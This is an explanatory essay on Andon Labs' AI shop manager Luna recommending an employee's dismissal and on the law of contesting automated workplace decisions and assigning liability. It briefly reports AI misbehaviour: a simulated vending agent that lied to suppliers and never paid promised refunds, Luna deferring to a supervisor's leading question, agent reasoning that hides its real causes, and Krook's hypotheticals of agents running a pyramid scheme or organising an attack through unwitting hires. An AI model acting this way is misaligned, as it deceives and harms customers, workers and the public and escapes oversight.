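In July, Luna became the first language model known to have decided to dismiss an employee. Time reported the case on 14 August in *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026). Andon Labs published its own account, *AI bosses are slow to fire and quick to hire*, the same day.

The decision took place in six steps:

1. Andon Labs asked Luna whether the shop had basic rules for its staff. It had none, so Luna immediately wrote a handbook. Three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a written warning, and more could lead to dismissal.
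2. The handbook dropped out of the model's working memory. One employee then arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, and Luna did nothing.
3. Months later, a member of Andon Labs' staff told Luna to search its memory for the rules. It found the handbook, noticed the lateness and recommended a formal warning.
4. The staff member replied that several conversations with the employee had already taken place offline, and asked Luna to consider whether the shop was "really the right fit".
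5. Luna recommended dismissal.
6. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

The rule in the first step comes from Goryachev (2026), in *The AI Manager Wrote the Rule*. The exchange in the third and fourth steps comes from the shop's logs, which Time obtained. The Indian Express quotes them in *In a first, AI boss fires human employee in US*. At a rate of 17 late arrivals in 23 shifts, the employee would have reached three after about four shifts.

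TechFeed, a Japanese news site, adds that the employee once opened the shop 68 minutes late when working alone. Luna formally recorded only 6 of the 17 late arrivals. The employee also bought snacks on the company card, ignored instructions and left the shop floor without permission.

Lukas Petersson, the chief executive of Andon Labs, admitted to Time that the staff member had asked "a leading question" that signalled the desired outcome. He said that a human manager would have dismissed the employee much sooner, so the company didn't consider the decision unethical. Felix Carson, another employee at the shop, agreed that a human would have acted sooner.

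Both are probably right, but a human manager who acted sooner would also have given the employee an earlier chance to improve. Luna had told late employees not to worry. Someone who hears this from the boss after every late arrival might reasonably believe the lateness is excused, and the rule covered only unexcused lateness. The offline conversations may have corrected that impression, but if so, people were already doing the part of a manager's job that Luna had neglected.

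The human review didn't give the employee much protection either. Luna's own first choice was a warning, and a person pushed it towards dismissal before other people at the same company approved the result. Reviewers are useful when they might disagree with a decision, and here the company had made its preference clear before there was any decision to review. (The legal limits on automated dismissals are a separate question.)

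### Where the reports disagree

The two figures for lateness are compatible. The dismissed employee arrived late 17 times, and the total for everyone at the shop and the café was 27.

Sources disagree on whether the employee received any warnings. The Next Web says that Luna had issued several and arranged extra training, and Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers* also mentions a formal warning. Goryachev and LobsterBlog say there were none. The logs fit their account better, since Luna would have had little reason to recommend a formal warning as a first step if it had already given one. The other reports may be referring to the offline conversations.

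The shop's balance fell from $100,000 in March to $61,186 five months later, a loss of $38,814. Five months' rent alone would come to $37,500, leaving little of the loss to account for wages. Either Andon Labs pays some of the rent and wages separately, or the shop's sales covered the remaining costs.

The dismissed employee hasn't given an account of what happened. According to a Russian report, Профиль's *ИИ-агент впервые уволил человека*, Time asked the employee for comment but got no reply, and agreed with Andon Labs not to reveal the employee's identity. Nearly everything known about the employee's conduct therefore comes from the employer, directly or through its logs.

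### The replay on other models

Andon Labs replayed the case on seven leading models to test whether the dismissal was specific to Luna's model. It concluded in a post on X that "most models would have done the same".

How to interpret this result depends on where the replay started. If each model was given the staff member's leading question, the result may show only that models tend to agree with the person who supervises them. A more informative test would be to give them the attendance record and the handbook without any hint and check which of them recommended a warning. A harder test would be whether they noticed the lateness on their own, which Luna failed to do.

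A newer model didn't solve that problem. In July, when Luna was running on Claude Fable 5, an employee wrote that they would be half an hour late, then opened the shop 91 minutes late. Luna answered "no stress, get here safe" and logged the incident as "no issue".

In a separate test, Andon Labs made models choose between the interests of employees and those of the business. According to LobsterBlog, GLM 5.2 sided with the employees 63% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol sided with the business 74% of the time. So not every AI manager would be as lenient as Luna, though Mona was, even though it runs on another company's model.

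### What the staff contributed

The employees at the shop and the café were clearly more than sensors and actuators. The baristas told their manager what happens to an egg in a high-speed oven. They also disagreed with its purchases and mocked them in front of customers. Even the employee whom Luna dismissed, who ignored instructions and bought themselves snacks, counts against the instrument view.

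The employee who couldn't sell the mugs came closest to being an instrument. The employee could presumably have taken the visitors' money, but had no permission and no manager to ask. An employee whose human manager was unreachable might have been just as stuck. But Luna was supposed to be available all the time, so the company may have seen no need to authorize anyone else to take payments.

The dismissal also undermines premise 3 of the instrument view, that the AI sets the goal and the steps. Andon Labs set the goal, which was profit. When Luna made its most important decision about an employee, people prompted it to look at the evidence, told it what it had missed and indicated which answer they wanted, so Luna was arguably the instrument in that exchange, if anyone was.

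Carson kept all of this independence and still disliked the arrangement. He acknowledged that Luna was lenient, but told Time that he found working for an AI disgusting and did it because he needed a job. Asked whether AI managers would become common, he said, "I would at least hope not." His dislike is hard to reconcile with the substitution view, unless he would have disliked the same job under a person.

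### A small and unusual case

These experiments can't show how most people would fare under an AI manager. The shop had only two full-time workers at first and the café had two baristas, and Andon Labs paid them whether or not the business earned anything. A guardrail system compares what Luna does with its instructions and alerts the company if Luna breaks a rule, and Lukas Petersson says the company would overrule an illegal or unethical decision. An owner with hundreds of shops would probably not watch each manager so closely. (Who would be liable for the manager's mistakes is a further question.)

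Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop other than marketing its owner, and admits that reporting on it helps. Andon Labs benefits from attention to its experiments, but it has also published a lot that makes its agents look foolish. It described the dismissal as "a single event and admittedly one where we had to remind her to act". A company that journalists are watching has a strong reason to treat its employees well, and few warehouses get that kind of attention.

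Lukas Petersson told Time that Luna's lenient management had contributed to the shop's losses, and that developers are increasingly training models "to be more ruthless and to follow goals". If people let such models dismiss employees, he said, "maybe this is a future humans don't want to live in". Andon Labs has already seen some of this ruthlessness in its simulation of a vending-machine business, where the agent promised customers refunds that it never paid and lied to suppliers about competitors' prices, according to Sábado's *Café experimental sueco tem baristas humanos*.

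A stricter manager might not have saved the shop. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relays that an SFGate reporter found no customers there in September. Opening 91 minutes late costs a business little money if nobody is waiting outside. It would cost a busy warehouse much more, so owners there would have a stronger reason to choose a model that favors the business.

They could also make that choice quickly. A company that wants its human managers to be harsher has to replace them or persuade them to change, and some will refuse. Andon Labs changed the model behind Luna while the same people were working in the shop. A chain that used one model everywhere could change how it treats all its employees overnight, and none of the managers would object.

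## Whether workers can question and overturn an AI's decisions

If no manager in a chain would object to harsher treatment, the employees have to object themselves. Whether this gets them anywhere depends on contestability. A worker who wants to overturn a decision has to get through four steps:

1. She finds out that there has been a decision about her.
2. She learns the reason for it.
3. She reaches someone with the power to change it.
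4. She gets it changed.

Failing at any one of these leaves the decision in place, so the share of wrong decisions that workers overturn is a product:

share overturned = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄

Here p₁ is the share of affected workers who get through the first step, p₂ is the share of that group who get through the second, and so on. Suppose a company's software makes 100 wrong decisions (the numbers are invented). If 90% of the workers notice, 60% of those learn the reason, half of those reach someone with the power to change the decision, and half of those persuade that person, the workers overturn 13 or 14 decisions. A reviewer who accepted every justified complaint would raise the number only to 27, because most of the wrong decisions would never reach the reviewer.

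### People and software at each step

Workers usually notice the big decisions. *FareShare* (2025), a paper about a tool for labour organisers, describes how Uber and Lyft drivers learn by pop-up, text message or email that they have lost access to their accounts. Smaller decisions are harder to spot, because a driver can't see rides the app never offered her. A human supervisor can also quietly give the best shifts to his friends, but his staff can compare rotas.

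Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, describe a 2020 ruling by a Bologna court that the food delivery company Deliveroo had unlawfully penalised its riders. The company's system reduced riders' access to shifts if they had missed work, even when they were ill or on strike. A rider offered fewer shifts could easily have assumed it was a quiet week and not realised it was a penalty.

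Software can log every factor behind a decision, whereas a human supervisor may forget his reasons or think of more respectable ones afterwards. But the log doesn't help a worker who can't see it, and an AI manager's own explanation may not match it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research showing that the reasoning an AI agent presents may not reflect what drove its actions. A worker could therefore refute the stated reason and still lose, because the decision had a different cause.

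When software replaces a supervisor, the biggest loss for workers is probably access to someone with the power to change a decision. Some couriers have been told that nobody had manual control over their deliveries. A supervisor who works in the same building is easy to find, and he can usually undo his own decisions. Human managers can be out of reach too, and many employees have heard from a supervisor that head office made the decision and he can't change it. But someone at head office can change the rule, just as someone at a delivery company can change the software. If nobody can correct one courier's deliveries, it is because the company never gave anyone the means to do it.

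Even a human manager who is easy to reach may refuse to change his mind because it would embarrass him. Software has no such pride, but a language model may be too easy to persuade, as Luna was when employees asked for more money. The outcome then depends on who asks and how, which is unfair to a colleague who accepted the first answer. More conventional systems tend to be too hard to persuade. The Amazon courier in Donoghue's study who asked for some slack on a first shift got much the same message twice.

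### The GDPR and the Uber drivers

The oldest of the current European rules on the subject is in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) breaks the article down into four conditions:

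- there is a decision
- it rests solely on the processing
- the processing is automated
- the decision has legal effects for the person, or affects her in a similarly significant way

A company may use such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. When it relies on a contract or consent, it still has to let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. This may not require much. *The European Union general data protection regulation*, an early guide to the law, suggests that a company could protect its customers' interests with a phone line on which they can ask a human to reconsider.

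If a program dismissed Jane on its own, the dismissal would meet all four conditions, but the program's instruction to mop the restroom would not, because the effect on her is too small. An AI manager could therefore direct someone's whole working day without Article 22 applying to any of its orders.

On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three cases that London drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. According to *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on the rulings (Metikoš, 2023), the drivers wanted to know how the companies' algorithms matched them with passengers, set fares and calculated the probability that a driver was committing fraud.

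Some of the drivers had lost their Uber accounts over alleged fraud. According to *April 2023*, WageIndicator's summary of their case, Uber had no personal contact with them and never heard their side. Uber claimed that its risk team in Krakow had investigated each case by hand. The court had no examples of, or figures on, cases where the team spoke to a blocked driver before making the final decision.

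The outcome depended on whether the team's work counted as human involvement. Under guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities, the person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The court found no evidence that the team's reviews were much more than "a purely symbolic act", so it treated the deactivations as solely automated. The ruling overturned the lower court's decision, as the London barristers' chambers Fountain Court points out.

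The court granted most of the drivers' requests but rejected one driver's. It required Uber and Ola to disclose the factors behind their automated decisions and roughly how much weight each had, in enough detail for the drivers to understand the reasons. The companies argued that this would expose their trade secrets, but the court replied that they could protect these without withholding everything. Uber faced a penalty of €584,000 in October 2023 after failing to comply, according to Eurofound (2023). Because the drivers had asked for information, winning entitled them only to the reasons for the decisions.

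Metikoš criticises the court for limiting this right to solely automated decisions. If a person makes the final decision, the worker has no right under this rule to an explanation of the algorithm's part in it, even if that part was crucial. Oddly, this means that an employer that takes human review more seriously has to tell workers less about its software. Austria's data protection authority had interpreted the same rule more broadly in 2020, and Metikoš hopes that the authority's interpretation will prevail.

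The EU's Court of Justice has since made it harder for companies to avoid Article 22 by adding a person at the end of the process. Its *SCHUFA* ruling concerned credit scores that lenders used to decide on loans. According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), the test is whether the final decision was decisively based on the automated one, even if the person responsible could have decided otherwise. A manager who always follows the software's recommendation may therefore not be enough to avoid Article 22.

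*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) reports that Britain has loosened its rules since leaving the EU and now permits most solely automated decisions by default. Companies must still tell people about these decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

### A fine of €825 million

According to an early guide to the GDPR, companies would have little to fear from Article 22. A similar, older European rule had been a "dead letter", and the new one would probably be used rarely too. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for breaking Article 22 and for not telling drivers enough about its automated decisions.

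The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered 2018 to 2022, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, from the EDPB, the body in which the EU's data protection authorities cooperate. Uber's software had temporarily deactivated some drivers on suspicion of fraud and deactivated others temporarily or permanently because of low ratings. *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French regulator CNIL, describes a complete absence of human intervention in these decisions.

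Uber disputes this. In a news report carried by Formosa Deportiva, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966m for automating driver suspensions*, the company said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated a permanent deactivation. It also called the fine disproportionate, since only 126 drivers in Europe had lost their accounts in 2021 because of low ratings. That would be about €6.5 million per driver. But the count of 126 covers one year out of five and leaves out drivers the software suspended for suspected fraud. Uber has appealed, and there is no final ruling yet.

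Another case could matter more for drivers' daily work. An organisation called WIE International is suing Uber, claiming that the company's automated pay-setting and ride allocation also violate Article 22, according to a document on Rechtspraak, the Dutch courts' website. A decision about one ride has little effect, but together these decisions determine a driver's income. If the claim succeeds, Article 22 would apply to how software directs work as well as how it ends someone's job.

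### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive (2024/2831) deals with all four steps. It covers the roughly 43 million people in the EU who find work through platforms such as Uber and Deliveroo. If a platform directs and controls their work, the law presumes that they are employees unless the platform proves otherwise.

The directive forbids platforms to process data about a worker's emotional or psychological state, monitor her private conversations, track her when she is off duty, or use her data to predict whether she will join a union. Human Rights Watch's *EU: Act Now on Gig Worker Protections* (2026) lists most of these bans. They protect workers where appeals can't, because a worker can hardly contest a prediction she doesn't know about.

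Under Articles 10 and 11, only a human may restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, and the worker can demand an explanation of any decision that an automated system took or supported. The word "supported" closes the gap that Metikoš found in the Dutch rulings, because a platform can't avoid explaining its software by having a person sign off. For the most serious decisions, including a refusal to pay, the worker gets written reasons by the day the decision takes effect.

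The platform must also give workers a contact person with the authority to discuss the decision with them. The couriers who were told that nobody had manual control would at least have had a person to discuss it with. If a worker requests a review, the platform must send her a reasoned written reply within two weeks. If the decision violated her rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is no longer possible, compensate her.

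Most of these workers can't use the new rights yet. A directive requires governments to pass laws, and a worker generally can't enforce it against a private company until her own government has done so. Only four of the 27 member states met the deadline of 2 December 2026: Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. That count is EUobserver's, as reported in 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). Simet and Bacciarelli, writing the day before the deadline, counted only three, leaving out Lithuania.

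Several other countries already met some of the directive's requirements. Malta and Cyprus had laws that gave platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted some of the other rules. Eurofound (2026) reported that the German government had not published a draft by late September. It still had none two months later. Governments that are late risk fines. In 2025 the Court of Justice fined Germany €34 million for delays with a directive on whistle-blowers.

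The directive also applies only to platforms, so it gives no rights to warehouse pickers or to the baristas at Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, even though an AI directs the baristas more closely than Uber's app directs its drivers. RentAHuman might count as a platform if it used software to monitor or direct the people it lists. But the duties would then fall on RentAHuman, even if the worker's complaint was about the AI agent that hired her.

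### Ordinary employers in Europe and California

The EU's AI Act is broader and would apply to warehouses and burger restaurants as well as platforms. It classifies software as high-risk if an employer uses it to hire, promote or dismiss people, to monitor their performance, or to assign tasks based on their behaviour or personal traits. The employer must tell workers about the system before using it and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027.

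Metikoš complained in 2023 that the draft of the Act gave the people affected no right to an explanation. The final version gives them one for serious decisions based on a high-risk system's output, even if the decision isn't solely automated. The Act also bans software that infers employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The postponement didn't affect this ban, which has applied since February 2025.

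California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the "No Robo Bosses" bill in October 2025. The bill would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers, and Newsom objected that its notice requirements would cover even harmless tools. In September 2026, the state enacted a law against dismissals by AI alone. Its reach, like that of the word "solely" in the GDPR, depends largely on how much a person has to do before a decision no longer counts as the AI's alone.

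### What a human reviewer can and can't do

These laws rely heavily on human reviewers, but there is good reason to doubt that reviewers catch most mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues describe two biases. People accept a system's suggestions even when they are wrong, which psychologists call automation bias, and they are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own view. Users also stop paying close attention to what they approve when an agent keeps asking for approval.

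Practice may make this worse. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its human operator is to step in when it fails, which she called an irony of automation. A supervisor who has spent years approving an AI's assessments of staff he rarely meets would probably struggle to recognise an unfair one. However, much of the evidence that Mitchell and colleagues cite comes from people using AI to write code or essays. A reviewer may be more careful when someone's job is at stake, or less careful if that person is a stranger in another country.

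Green (2021) argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that people can't perform the oversight such policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore make faulty algorithms look more legitimate than they are. His argument about governments applies just as well to employers. A company can defend an unfair dismissal more easily when it can point to a human reviewer, even if that reviewer changed nothing.

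The AI Act requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, but awareness is unlikely to be enough by itself. A reviewer also needs time, information, authority and protection from punishment for disagreeing.

A reviewer who has to clear 200 cases in a seven-hour shift has about two minutes for each, enough to read the software's conclusion but not to phone the driver, who may be the only one who knows what happened. Uber's systems suspended some drivers for unnecessary detours, but a reviewer could not tell from a map if the police had closed the road. Seeing the evidence and the driver's reply before the software's conclusion would also help reviewers.

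Reviewers need authority because, as the couriers' case illustrates, a sympathetic person who can't change a decision can't help the worker. The risk that reviewers will be punished is easier to overlook. If a company's software also counts how many cases each reviewer closes, one who investigates properly will look slow. If her boss has already made clear what he wants, as happened with Luna's recommendation to dismiss an employee, she will see little point in objecting. The Platform Work Directive protects people who oversee these systems from dismissal and discipline for doing their job, but a reviewer who wants a promotion may still prefer to agree.

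How often reviewers overrule the software doesn't show how well they catch its mistakes. If they overrule it in 1% of cases, the software may be making few mistakes, or the reviewers may be missing most of them. A company could find out by mixing in decisions it knows are wrong. If reviewers caught only 2 of 20 planted mistakes, the company would know that its safeguard hardly worked.

Some decisions change after review. Human Rights Watch surveyed platform workers in Texas, and nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of those, or roughly one in seven of all the workers surveyed, said they were later cleared of wrongdoing. The figures are self-reported and don't show who cleared the workers or how long it took. Still, they suggest that the software made many mistakes and that complaining was often worth the trouble.

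### The same faults in human managers

An employer might object that these laws hold software to a standard that human managers don't meet. In California, as in nearly every other US state, a supervisor can fire a worker without giving a reason, as long as the real reason isn't an illegal one, such as her race. If he fires her because he dislikes her, she may have no way to appeal. If a human can decide on a whim, it is hard to see why a worker rated too slow by a program should be entitled to a human decision. Software might even treat her better, since the Alibaba warehouse workers thought their assignments were fairer when they came from a machine.

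The usual reply is that software makes mistakes on a larger scale. A supervisor with a grudge can harm a few dozen people, whereas a badly designed fraud rule applies to every driver in every city on the same day. A supervisor also has reasons to hesitate that a program doesn't, because dismissing someone takes time and usually an unpleasant conversation. Requiring a human to make the decision restores some of that hesitation. This is a reasonable argument for regulating automated dismissals more strictly, but it doesn't show that dismissals by humans need no regulation.

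The objection is a better argument for extending these rights than for abolishing them. A worker who has lost her income needs to know why and to have someone reconsider the decision, whether a person or an algorithm made it. In countries with strong employment law, employees already have much of this protection against human managers, so the directive's presumption of employment may help couriers more than its rules on algorithms do.

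The substitution view is therefore right that many of these workers' difficulties come from their contracts rather than the software. But even a courier with a perfect contract would need someone who could change her deliveries, and a company that replaces its supervisors with software has removed the people who used to do that.

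## Who is responsible for what a directed person does

When a company replaces its supervisors with software, it also removes people whom an injured stranger could blame or sue. Suppose Jane's supervisor is in a hurry and tells her to wheel a trolley of cooking-oil drums along the pavement to the restaurant by herself, though the job needs two people. Jane can see that the load is too heavy, but she obeys. The trolley gets away from her on a slope and breaks a passer-by's leg.

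The same instruction could come from an AI manager at the restaurant, from an AI client whose operator (the person who runs it) is known, or from an AI client whose operator nobody can find. The answers below are based on English and American law, and some are predictions because courts have decided very few cases about AI.

### A human supervisor

Jane owes the passer-by compensation if she was careless, even though she was doing her job. The Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006), a summary of US law that judges often rely on, states this rule. The supervisor is liable too, because his order was careless.

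The company is liable for both of them. Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* explains that, under vicarious liability, an employer answers for an employee's wrongs even if the employer isn't personally at fault. The passer-by will normally claim from the company rather than from Jane, because the company usually has insurance. The wrong must be connected with her work, so if Jane had rammed an ex-boyfriend with the trolley, the company probably wouldn't have to pay.

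People who hire an independent contractor usually aren't liable for the contractor's carelessness. If you hire a removal firm and its driver hits a cyclist, the cyclist has no claim against you, because the firm runs its own business and decides how to do the work. But you may be liable if you chose someone obviously unfit, gave a careless instruction, or kept control over how the contractor worked.

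A jury recently decided a case much like Jane's on the basis of control. In February 2024, an Instacart driver in Portland, Oregon, was using her phone to find a customer's address when she turned left into a 74-year-old man on a Vespa, who died of his injuries. Law & Crime's *Jury says Instacart app 'distracted' driver* reports that the jury found Instacart had "the right to control" her actions and awarded the man's estate about $16 million. According to the family's lawyer, the company had argued that its drivers were independent contractors and their own bosses.

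Uber has lost similar arguments. In September 2026, an arbitrator held it vicariously liable for the negligence of a driver who had pulled over beside a California highway, where a vehicle struck and killed his 23-year-old passenger. Fortune's *Arbitrator says Uber was 'vicariously liable' for a driver's negligence* (2026) reports that the arbitrator awarded her parents $40 million.

Agency law offers another way to hold a company liable. An agent is someone who acts on a principal's behalf and under its control, with the consent of both. A principal may also be liable for someone who only appears to be its agent. JURIST's *Uber ordered to pay $8.5 million in bellwether sexual assault case* (2026) explains that this applies when a company's own conduct leads a customer to reasonably believe that a contractor is acting for it. An Arizona jury applied this rule and ordered Uber to pay a passenger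 who said her driver had raped her, although it did not find the company negligent, according to WTOP News' *Uber found liable in sexual assault case* (2026). Uber said it would appeal. The rule wouldn't help the passer-by, who didn't choose Jane because of a brand.

### An AI manager

If an AI manager gives the order, the company is still vicariously liable for Jane's carelessness, because she is still its employee.

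But suppose Jane wasn't careless. The drums looked empty, and only the manager had the delivery records showing that they were full. If the manager is human, he is at fault and the company is liable for his carelessness, but if the manager is an AI, nobody was careless in giving the order. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of judges, barristers and academics, addressed such cases in a legal statement in July 2026. As Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) summarises it, a company can be vicariously liable only for another legal person, and an AI isn't one.

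The passer-by would therefore have to show that the company itself was negligent, for instance because it ignored earlier accidents or never tested the system. That is often possible, but it takes more evidence than showing that a supervisor gave a stupid order.

Jane would be in a better position if the trolley had broken her own leg. An employer has a "non-delegable" duty to provide its staff with a safe system of work, which means that it remains liable even if it entrusts the job to someone else. The taskforce concluded that an employer would probably be liable if an AI caused the harm, even if the employer had not been negligent in using the AI. An employer doesn't normally owe this duty to passers-by.

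This difference arises only because the manager is an AI, so it counts against the substitution view. A legislature could easily remove the difference by making companies liable for their AI managers' orders as if a human manager had given them.

California has taken a smaller step. Under its *Civil Code section 1714.46*, anyone who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly harmed someone can't argue in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. The passer-by still has to prove that the company did something wrong. GovBuddy's *AB 316*, which reproduces the law's text, shows that defendants may still dispute causation and foreseeability and point to the fault of "any other person", who could be Jane.

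A claim against the AI's developer is less likely to succeed. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the taskforce thought that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for harm it causes while operating autonomously. But Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* reports that the taskforce also thought developers of general-purpose models usually wouldn't be liable for harm they couldn't foresee. The developer of a language model might not foresee an injury from a heavy trolley, even if a company that builds restaurant-management software on the model can. In the EU, a new Product Liability Directive covers software put on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes the manufacturer of a defective product liable for injuries without proof of negligence, although the victim must still prove the defect.

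### An AI client with a known operator

Now suppose an AI agent books Jane for $20 to move the same trolley for a man organising a street party. She is probably an independent contractor, so she has no employer to pay for her carelessness and may have no insurance.

The operator is liable for his own carelessness, such as telling the agent to get the drums moved as cheaply as possible when he knew how heavy they were, but he isn't automatically liable for what she does. The passer-by could also argue that the agent's instruction was really the operator's. The Restatement describes computer programs as "instrumentalities" of the people who use them, and on that view an order sent through an AI resembles one sent by letter. This argument is convincing if the operator asked for one person to move the drums, but less so if the agent invented that detail.

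How the agent directed her matters too. If it only named a time and place, Jane looks like a contractor. If it told her through an earpiece when to push and where to turn, the operator arguably had the right to control her, as the Oregon jury found Instacart did. So the less discretion Jane had, the stronger the case for making someone else pay. The instrument view goes further, since it implies that only the operator or the AI acted, but Jane is still liable if she was careless.

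Whether she counts as an employee can change the amounts considerably. Suppose a California jury puts the passer-by's medical costs and lost wages at $40,000 and her pain and suffering at $60,000. It decides that Jane was 30% at fault and the operator 70%. In California, each of them can owe the whole of the financial loss but only their own share of the compensation for pain:

40,000 + 0.7 × 60,000 = $82,000

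The passer-by can collect $82,000 from the operator but has to get the other $18,000 from Jane, who may not have it. If Jane had been the operator's employee, the operator would have owed the full $100,000, because an employer is also liable for the employee's share.

### An AI client with no identifiable operator

An operator owes the passer-by the same amount whether or not he can be traced, but the passer-by can't collect from someone she can't find. The marketplace where the agent hired Jane may have payment records, and a court could order it to disclose them. If the agent paid in cryptocurrency and ran on a freely downloadable model, the passer-by may still be unable to identify the operator.

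Jane is then the only person the passer-by can sue. She owes no more than before, and nothing if the drums really did look empty, but the passer-by's lawyer has a much stronger reason to argue that she should have noticed they were not empty.

| Who gives the order | The worker | The employer | The operator | The AI's developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human supervisor | Liable if careless, but the employer normally pays | Liable for the worker and the supervisor | There is no AI operator | There is no AI developer |
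| AI manager in a company | The same | Liable for the worker, but for the AI's order only if the company was itself at fault or had a non-delegable duty | The employer is the operator | Possibly liable if the product was defective or the harm foreseeable |
| AI client, known operator | Liable if careless, with no employer to pay | None, unless a court treats the operator or the marketplace as one | Liable for his own carelessness, and for the worker's if he controlled her work | The same |
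| AI client, unknown operator | Liable if careless, and the likeliest target | None, unless the marketplace counts as one | Liable in principle, but nobody can collect | Possibly liable, but it is hard to prove what the operator told the agent |

### Following orders

Jane might say in each of these cases that she did only what she was told. In criminal law, this argument is called superior orders, and it rarely succeeds. The charter of the Nuremberg tribunal, which tried leading Nazis after the Second World War, ruled it out as a defence and allowed it only as a reason for a lighter sentence. The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, is slightly less strict. It excuses someone who was legally obliged to obey and didn't know that the order was unlawful, provided the order was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count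 as manifestly unlawful.

An ordinary employee has an even weaker defence, because no law obliges her to commit a crime for her employer. English law excuses some crimes committed under a threat of death or serious injury, but a threat of dismissal isn't enough. This fits Fischer and Ravizza's idea that people are responsible when they can respond to reasons, since an order doesn't stop a worker from seeing that a load is too heavy.

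The taskforce applied the same reasoning to people who follow an AI's advice. In its example, a driver takes a route that an AI planned, even though he knows that it is hazardous and that a safer one exists. If he gets hurt and sues, he will probably receive less in damages because he was partly at fault.

Orders still matter as evidence of what a worker could reasonably believe. If a supervisor who has seen the delivery records tells Jane that the drums are empty, she may be entitled to believe him. An AI manager that has been reliable and has access to the same records might deserve as much trust. But a pedestrian who accepts an errand from an unknown agent, as in Lee's scenario with the package and the bench, has much less reason to assume that somebody has checked the errand.

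### Innocent agents

Criminal law has its own version of the instrument view. Under the doctrine of innocent agency, someone who uses an unknowing person to commit a crime is as guilty as if he had committed it himself. The legal scholar Glanville Williams wrote that in such cases "the physical actor is treated as a puppet". In a sixteenth-century English case, a man called Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she passed it to their child, who died. Saunders was the murderer because his wife knew nothing about the poison.

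The doctrine depends on what the person knew, not on how detailed the instructions were. Saunders's wife decided for herself to give the apple to the child, and she was still an innocent agent. A getaway driver who knows about the robbery isn't one, even if he follows the robber's directions turn by turn. The instrument view treats a worker as an instrument because she has little discretion, whereas the law does so because somebody has kept the facts from her.

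AI agents are well suited to hiding a plan from the people who carry it out. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) imagines a user who gets an agent to organise a terrorist attack. The agent hires one person to buy fertiliser, another to buy a backpack, and others to rent storage space, find out where a big match will take place and buy tickets. Each errand is legal. None of these people knows about the others, so they are all innocent agents and the user is guilty.

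The doctrine works here because there is a guilty person above the innocent ones. Krook's next case has no such person. A user tells an agent to "make me lots of money" and goes away. The agent sets up a pyramid scheme and hires people through Fiverr, a freelance marketplace, to register a company and run its meetings. The user returns a few weeks later and is horrified by what the agent has done.

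Under the doctrine of innocent agency, a person who uses unwitting people to commit a crime is guilty of it, and they are innocent. If a human assistant had directed the freelancers in this case, the assistant would be guilty. But an AI can't be guilty, because it isn't a legal person and has no guilty mind in the legal sense. The user didn't intend a crime, the developer didn't foresee one, and the freelancers may have known nothing, so the doctrine doesn't make anyone responsible.

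English courts have dealt with a simpler case. In 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail told a chatbot on the app Replika that he planned to kill the Queen, and it replied, "That's very wise." Krook points out that a human who said this could have been guilty as an accessory, since the Court of Appeal has suggested that even replying "oh goody" to a murderer's plan is enough. Chail was guilty, but because the reply came from a chatbot, there was no accessory to prosecute.

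### How large is the gap?

Krook describes five scenarios and asks whether the user, the AI, the developer and the hired people would each be liable, which makes 20 outcomes. The party is clearly liable in one and not liable in nine. In the other ten, liability depends on what someone knew, intended or neglected. Krook concludes that the law needs reform.

This count overstates the gap, because five of the 20 outcomes concern the AI itself, which would not be convicted in any case, and because most people connected with a crime are normally innocent of it. A better test is whether each scenario leaves at least one person responsible. The scenario with a criminal user clearly does, and in the other four it depends mainly on what the users and the hired people knew.

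If none of them knew about the pyramid scheme, there may not have been a crime, because most serious crimes require a guilty mind. When a faulty machine kills a worker and nobody was reckless or negligent, nobody is guilty of murder, and the law relies on safety regulation and compensation. The scheme could be treated the same way. Its victims could sue the user, who would have to explain why he gave an agent a credit card, an open-ended goal and no supervision. He would commit a crime if he discovered the scheme and kept the money.

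The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* supports this reply where compensation is concerned. The taskforce saw "no conceptual reason" why ordinary negligence law couldn't apply to AI failures. But its statement isn't binding, and it covers only non-deliberate harm in private law, so it doesn't answer Krook's question about crime.

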